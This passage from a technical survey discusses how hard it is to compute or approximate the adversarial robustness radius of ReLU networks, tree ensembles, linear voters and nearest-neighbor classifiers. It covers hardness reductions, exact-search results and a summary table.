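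In a ReLU network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, the units' boundaries divide the input space into at most about nᵈ regions. The score is linear on each region, so solving one convex program per region gives the radius. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list the regions layer by layer and obtain a running time of n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial, for ℓ − 1 hidden layers. This is slow even for small networks, since a single layer of 100 units with ten inputs can produce about 2 × 10¹³ regions.

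They also show that one cannot do much better. Their reduction encodes the search for a clique of k nodes, one from each of k groups, as a problem about a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs. Each node gets a number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which all sums of two numbers are different. An input selects a node by taking that node's number as its value. Some hidden units produce a spike of height 1 when an input equals the number of a node in the right group. Others do so when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two linked nodes. The spikes add up to k + k(k − 1)/2 only if the selected nodes form a clique, and otherwise the total is lower by at least 1.

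Assuming that 3-SAT needs exponential time, the exponent must therefore grow in proportion to d. Approximating a network's highest output within any factor is also hard, because an approximation would show whether the output can be positive.

Depth makes networks harder than the other model classes in one respect. A tree ensemble with 60 splits on a single feature has at most 61 intervals, which an algorithm can simply check. A deep network with one input can have far more. The function

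max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and it takes two units. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and thirty copies give 2²⁹ peaks, about half a billion, from 60 units.

Bassan and colleagues proved in *Additive Models Explained* that checking whether a network's output can enter a given range is NP-hard even with one real input. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem remains NP-hard with only four units per layer. They encode a truth assignment to n variables as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so (true, false, true) becomes 0.131, which is 29/64. One part of the network outputs zero only near the 2ⁿ numbers that encode assignments, so that inputs between them cannot count as solutions. The remaining layers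 extract one digit at a time and check the clauses.

The problem is easy with one unit per layer, because the output only rises or only falls and has few pieces. Its complexity is open for two and three units per layer when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that approximating the worst-case output of width-4 networks to within a small constant error is NP-hard.

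If every unit in a network outputs its weighted sum without applying a ReLU, the whole network is a linear function, however many layers it has. Its robustness radius then has the same simple formula as that of a linear classifier, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions become linear programs.

### Small trained networks

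Like the theorems for trees, these theorems concern the worst case. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) searched for exact minimum distances on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier output each of the nine other digits.

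Under ℓ∞, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those, the exact distance was on average 11.6% smaller than the distance a strong attack had found, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. Under ℓ1, only 6 searches finished.

So an attack can come close to the true distance even on networks for which no approximation ratio is guaranteed. The exact method, however, had difficulty solving even a very small network, while the integer program for trees had solved ensembles of 1,000 trees a year earlier. Robust training helped the exact searches on the network finish, the opposite of its effect on large tree ensembles. After robust training, 81 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches finished, although the distances were about four times as large.

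### Where each model stands

In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time and "hard" means NP-complete. The rows are sorted by the last column, which gives the best approximation ratio that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee if P ≠ NP. N is the number of same-class training points. The nearest-neighbor classifiers use the same distance that measures the robustness radius.

| Model | Features | Distance | Existence | Distance question | Best ratio |
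|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | real | ℓp, p ≥ 1 | easy | easy | exact |
| Linear | 0/1 | Hamming | easy | easy | exact |
| Fixed number of linear voters | real | ℓp, p ≥ 1 | easy | easy | exact |
| Single tree, or a fixed number of trees | real or 0/1 | any ℓp | easy | easy | exact |
| Sum of stumps | real | ℓ0, ℓ∞ | easy | easy | exact |
| k-NN, fixed k (including 1-NN) | real | ℓ2 | easy | easy | exact |
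| Linear | 0/1 | unequal costs | easy | hard | 1 + ε |
| Sum of stumps | real | ℓp, 0 < p < ∞ | easy | hard | 1 + ε |
| 1-NN, one same-class point | real | ℓ1 | easy | hard | 1 + ε |
| 1-NN | 0/1 | Hamming | easy | hard | about ln N |
| Three linear voters | 0/1 | Hamming | hard | hard | none |
| Many linear voters | real | ℓp, p ≥ 1 | hard | hard | none |
| Boosted trees, random forests | real or 0/1 | any ℓp | hard | hard | none |
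| k-NN, fixed k ≥ 3 | 0/1 | Hamming | hard | hard | none |
| 3-NN | real | ℓ1 | hard | hard | none |
| k-NN, k part of the input | real | ℓ2 | hard | hard | none |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | real or 0/1 | any ℓp | hard | hard | none |
| 1-NN, many same-class points | real | ℓ1 | easy | hard | unknown, but not below about ln N |
| 1-NN | real | ℓp, p = 3, 4, … | easy | unknown | unknown |

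The existence question is hard in every row marked "none", which by itself rules out an approximation ratio. Some guarantee is usually possible when the existence question is easy.

For 0/1 features, a known input with the other label still gives a crude guarantee, and this guarantee is close to the best possible for networks, as it is for trees. Adding one unit to the 3-SAT network shows this. The unit computes max(0, z₁ + … + z_K − K + 1), which is 0 unless all K new inputs are 1, and its output weight is the number of clauses. The radius is then K if the formula is unsatisfiable and at most the number of variables if it is satisfiable.

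### Expressiveness is not the cause

A model's radius might be inapproximable because the model is expressive, meaning that it can represent very complicated ways of labeling inputs. This explanation is consistent with networks and boosted trees, which are expressive and have inapproximable radii, and with linear classifiers, which are much less expressive and have radii that can be approximated.

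But the idea fails in both directions. A 1-NN classifier can fit any consistently labeled training data, and with enough points it can approximate a decision boundary of any shape. A single decision tree can do the same if it has enough leaves. Yet polynomial-time algorithms compute the exact radius for a single tree and, under Euclidean distance, for 1-NN.

Three linear voters, by contrast, are not very expressive. On n features that are each 0 or 1, there are at most 2^(n²) different linear classifiers, so three voters can produce at most 2^(3n²) labelings. With ten features, they can produce at most 2³⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labelings. But even the existence question is NP-hard for three voters.

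The expressive power of a small model matters more. A tree or a 1-NN classifier needs a separate leaf or training point for every separate region of a label. A complicated boundary therefore makes the model large, and a polynomial-time algorithm is allowed more steps on a larger model. A model based on sums or votes can have a complicated boundary while remaining small.

If an input's closest training point under 1-NN is b, moving the input straight towards b reduces its distance to b by the amount moved, and its distance to any other training point by at most that amount. So b remains the closest, and the label stays the same all the way to b. Every region with the opposite label therefore contains a training point with that label, so going through the training points finds every such region.

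Suppose each of 20 depth-2 trees tests its own pair of features and outputs 0 if exactly one of the two is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. The sum reaches zero only if every tree outputs 0, so the ensemble accepts 2²⁰ separate boxes, about a million, with 80 leaves. ReLU networks can describe many separate regions even more compactly, as the thirty-fold zigzag shows.

The existence question can be easy even for a model with many regions. In this example the trees share no features, so an algorithm can satisfy them one at a time. Sums of stumps can also have exponentially many separate regions, but the best interval for one feature does not depend on the others. The question becomes hard when the parts of the model also constrain one another, as clause trees do when they share variables.

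The pattern holds in the known cases but has not been proved in general. It concerns the number of places where the other label could be, not the number where it is. For example, a 3-SAT formula with exactly one solution produces a network that accepts a single assignment, but the network's description doesn't show which one.

### Hamming 1-NN as a test

Computing the robustness radius of 1-NN is hard under Hamming distance, even though there are few regions. The argument about moving towards b still works, one flip at a time, so there are no more regions than opposite training points, and the existence question is trivial. But finding the point of a single region that is closest to x is as hard as set cover.

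Compact description therefore explains only the part of the table about whether any approximation ratio is possible. Where the regions are easy to find, the remaining difficulty is computing the distance to one of them. For 1-NN, this is a convex program under Euclidean distance, a knapsack problem under ℓ1 with one training point per class, and a set cover problem under Hamming distance.

Hamming 1-NN refutes the claim that the radius is always easy to compute for a model that lists its regions, but not the weaker claim about inapproximability within *any* factor.

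### Features, norms and the number of voters

Changing from 0/1 to real-valued features makes no difference to the existence question for tree ensembles or ReLU networks, but it makes a great difference for three linear voters. Suppose there are 20 features, and two of the voters together require them to add up to exactly 10, as in the subset-sum construction. If each feature is 0 or 1, there are 184,756 accepted inputs, and changing any single feature of an accepted input produces a rejected one. If the features can be any real numbers, the accepted inputs form one flat, connected slice, and a linear program finds a point on it.

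Trees and networks are different because they can turn a real-valued feature into a yes-or-no choice. A tree split depends only on which side of the threshold the feature's value is on. ReLU units can make intermediate values useless to an attacker, and Weng and colleagues use this in their proof for real inputs. They replace each input with a function that is positive only when the input is close to 1, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing half of a set.

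The same distinction explains much of the effect of the norm on nearest neighbors. Under ℓ1, a feature stops affecting the comparison between two training points once it has moved past both of them, so a classifier can be built that favors moving it all the way over moving it partway. This makes 3-NN hard with only four training points. Under Euclidean distance, the comparison between two points is linear, and a few linear conditions cannot force an all-or-nothing choice. Stumps always force such a choice, and for them the norm matters because it determines whether the features share a perturbation budget.

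Many linear conditions together can force a choice. In Johnson and Preparata's reduction, whole groups of inequalities only keep each coordinate away from zero, so the coordinate must be either positive or negative. This is why the problem is easy for linear voters on real-valued features when the number of voters is fixed and hard when it can grow. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) makes a similar point about an attacker who faces a random choice among many linear classifiers. Under ℓ2, finding the best attack is NP-hard because it amounts to training a linear classifier with as few errors as possible. Euclidean k-NN likewise becomes hard when k can grow.

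Artelt and colleagues observe that an ensemble of ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network, so ensembles of these networks are not a separate case. Adding up trees or taking a vote of linear classifiers usually produces a model outside the original class, which is why the problem has both easy and hard versions for these models.

Published overviews often merge these cases. The main table in Artelt and colleagues' survey gives one entry per model for the closest counterfactual:

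- *k-NN* is NP-complete, with a note that it is polynomial under ℓ2. The note does not mention that this requires a fixed k, or that under Hamming distance the existence question is trivial for k = 1 and NP-complete for k = 3.
- *Ensembles of perceptrons* are NP-complete. This holds for 0/1 features, but a fixed number of perceptrons with real-valued features has a polynomial-time algorithm for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.
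- *Additive trees* are NP-hard. The entry covers both sums of stumps, whose radius is easy to approximate within 1 + ε, and trees of depth 2, for which no ratio is possible.

The survey's text says that almost all the work assumes 0/1 features. But someone using the table to choose an explainable model would see the same result for 1-NN, which has a logarithmic guarantee under Hamming distance, and for a ReLU network, which has none.
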